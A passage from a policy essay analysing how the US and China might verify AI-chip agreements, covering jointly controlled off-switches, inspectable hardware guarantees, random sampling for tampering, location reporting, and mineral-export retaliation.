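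A mutual arrangement would apply the same obligations to Huawei's and Nvidia's AI chips, and to data centres in both Texas and Guizhou. The unofficial dialogue offers some evidence that Chinese experts would accept parts of such a system. Participants from both countries proposed a joint technical group to clarify licensing criteria for chips, and a similar arrangement for rare earths and magnets. They also suggested using technology to trace supply chains so that civilian goods could clear borders faster. The Chinese delegation did not speak for the government, though it included an official of the country's semiconductor industry association.

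Giving both governments equal control over the chips may still leave China exposed to a foreign shutdown, depending on what the chips do by default. If each chip needs a new licence every month, signed by both governments, either government could stop the other's chips by refusing to sign. If the chips instead keep running until both governments sign an order to stop them, neither can stop them alone. China's objection to a foreign off-switch would apply to the monthly licence but probably not to the joint order.

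An international body would not automatically solve the problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let an executive council disable chips remotely if it could not verify that their owner was complying. If China objects to dependence on any outsider, it would probably want a veto over such decisions. But if each member could block action against itself, the council would have little power over the countries that matter most.

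### Designs that both sides can inspect

Several researchers have proposed chips that would enforce an agreement without giving one country control. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a mechanism that would act as a trusted third party between states. A secure processor beside the AI chip would check the data going in and out, and could block a computation that broke the agreed rules. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains that the checks would run locally, so the chip would not have to send out details of its work. An agreed number of parties would have to approve any change to the rules. The design would be open source, so Chinese engineers could look for an off-switch themselves.

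This would partly meet the People's Daily's demand for "security proofs", but a published design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examines ways to detect tampering from design through to production. It finds that no single technique gives enough protection and recommends using several that overlap.

One such check would be to take apart a random sample of delivered chips. Suppose China buys 10,000 chips and inspectors from both countries examine 300 of them. If someone has altered 1 percent of the chips, the chance of finding at least one is:

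1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If someone has altered only ten chips, or 0.1 percent, the chance falls to about 26 percent. Both figures assume that the inspectors would recognize an altered chip, which is far from certain. Sampling should still work better against an off-switch than against spying, because an off-switch has little use unless many chips have it, while a few altered chips could be enough to steal secrets.

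The firmware would need checking too, since an update could add a shut-off after delivery. The owner would need the right to inspect or refuse updates, and the agreement would have to specify what happens when an owner refuses one that both governments have approved.

### Location reports without an off-switch

Location reports are probably the on-chip function China would find most acceptable, although Beijing might not welcome them. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, argues for a version in which the chip's owner runs the software. The chip would keep working normally even if the owner moved it to a forbidden country.

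Chinese officials have some reason to suspect that this would be only a first step. O'Gara and colleagues discuss using reliable location reports to find smuggled chips and deactivate them. Chinese companies also benefit from smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Beijing therefore has a practical reason to oppose accurate location reports, even if the chips can't be disabled.

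China's objections could depend partly on who receives the chips' location reports. Under China's dual-use regulations, a Chinese company may not agree to a foreign export control inspection without MOFCOM's consent. A scheme consistent with that rule would send location reports from chips in China to a Chinese agency, which would pass agreed figures, such as the number of chips at each site, to a joint body. American data centres would report through an American agency in the same way. The joint body would need a way to check the totals, perhaps by sending signals to randomly chosen chips. No government has proposed this scheme, and Washington might reject it because Beijing could interfere with the reports.

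China would also want something in return. Tang and Tran warn that each new monitoring requirement adds to buyers' fear of espionage and strengthens the case for domestic chips. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable monitoring could reduce the need for export controls, although governments might require extremely high confidence before relaxing them. Beijing would therefore have much more reason to accept location reports if they came with access to more chips than if they were added to the present restrictions.

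### China's means of retaliation

An agreement would also have to hold up if a country tried to break it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers shared export controls on AI chips, with licences issued by an international authority, and warns that a country could later abandon them. China could punish an American breach by restricting mineral exports. For example, if the United States disabled chips in China, MOFCOM could stop approving exports of heat-resistant magnets.

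This threat might make Beijing more willing to accept some risk, but it protects China less well than a chip that no foreigner can turn off. A magnet shortage takes weeks to stop a factory, and the threat will weaken as other countries open refineries. Chinese participants in the unofficial dialogue acknowledged that China could lose market share if it retaliated with rare earths. China can also retaliate by refusing to buy American chips, as it has done with the H20, though this also hurts its own AI companies.

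American negotiators have the opposite worry, that MOFCOM could answer a disagreement over chip inspections by delaying magnets for American carmakers, and a narrow AI agreement could then collapse over trade. Cui suggests three rules for trade talks that could reduce this danger. Neither side would introduce new restrictions during negotiations, both would gradually remove existing ones, and neither would reverse what they had agreed. If both governments had followed these rules in September 2025, Washington would not have issued the Affiliates Rule between rounds of talks, and China would not have answered with Announcement No. 61. The rules would also remove the incentive to introduce a new control just to trade it away.

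### How far the evidence goes

Six measures in three years are a small sample, and they are not independent. Most came during a trade war in which each government was reacting to the other. The measures are good evidence of what China does under pressure but weaker evidence of what it would accept in calmer conditions. Much of Announcement No. 61, one of the six, never took effect.

Chinese institutions may differ in their objections because the Ministry of Commerce handles trade and the Cyberspace Administration of China handles data security. The experts quoted here may know what officials think, but none of them can make commitments on the government's behalf. Those who write in public may also be defending a policy they would criticize in private.

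Different motives can also produce the same behaviour, as the H20 case showed. Better evidence would come from cases in which the motives lead to different choices, such as the following two, neither of which has happened. If Washington offered chips that Chinese engineers could inspect fully, and Beijing still refused them, dependence or industrial policy would explain the refusal better than security. If Washington lifted its chip controls and China kept its April 2025 licences, reciprocity would look like an even weaker defence of those licences.
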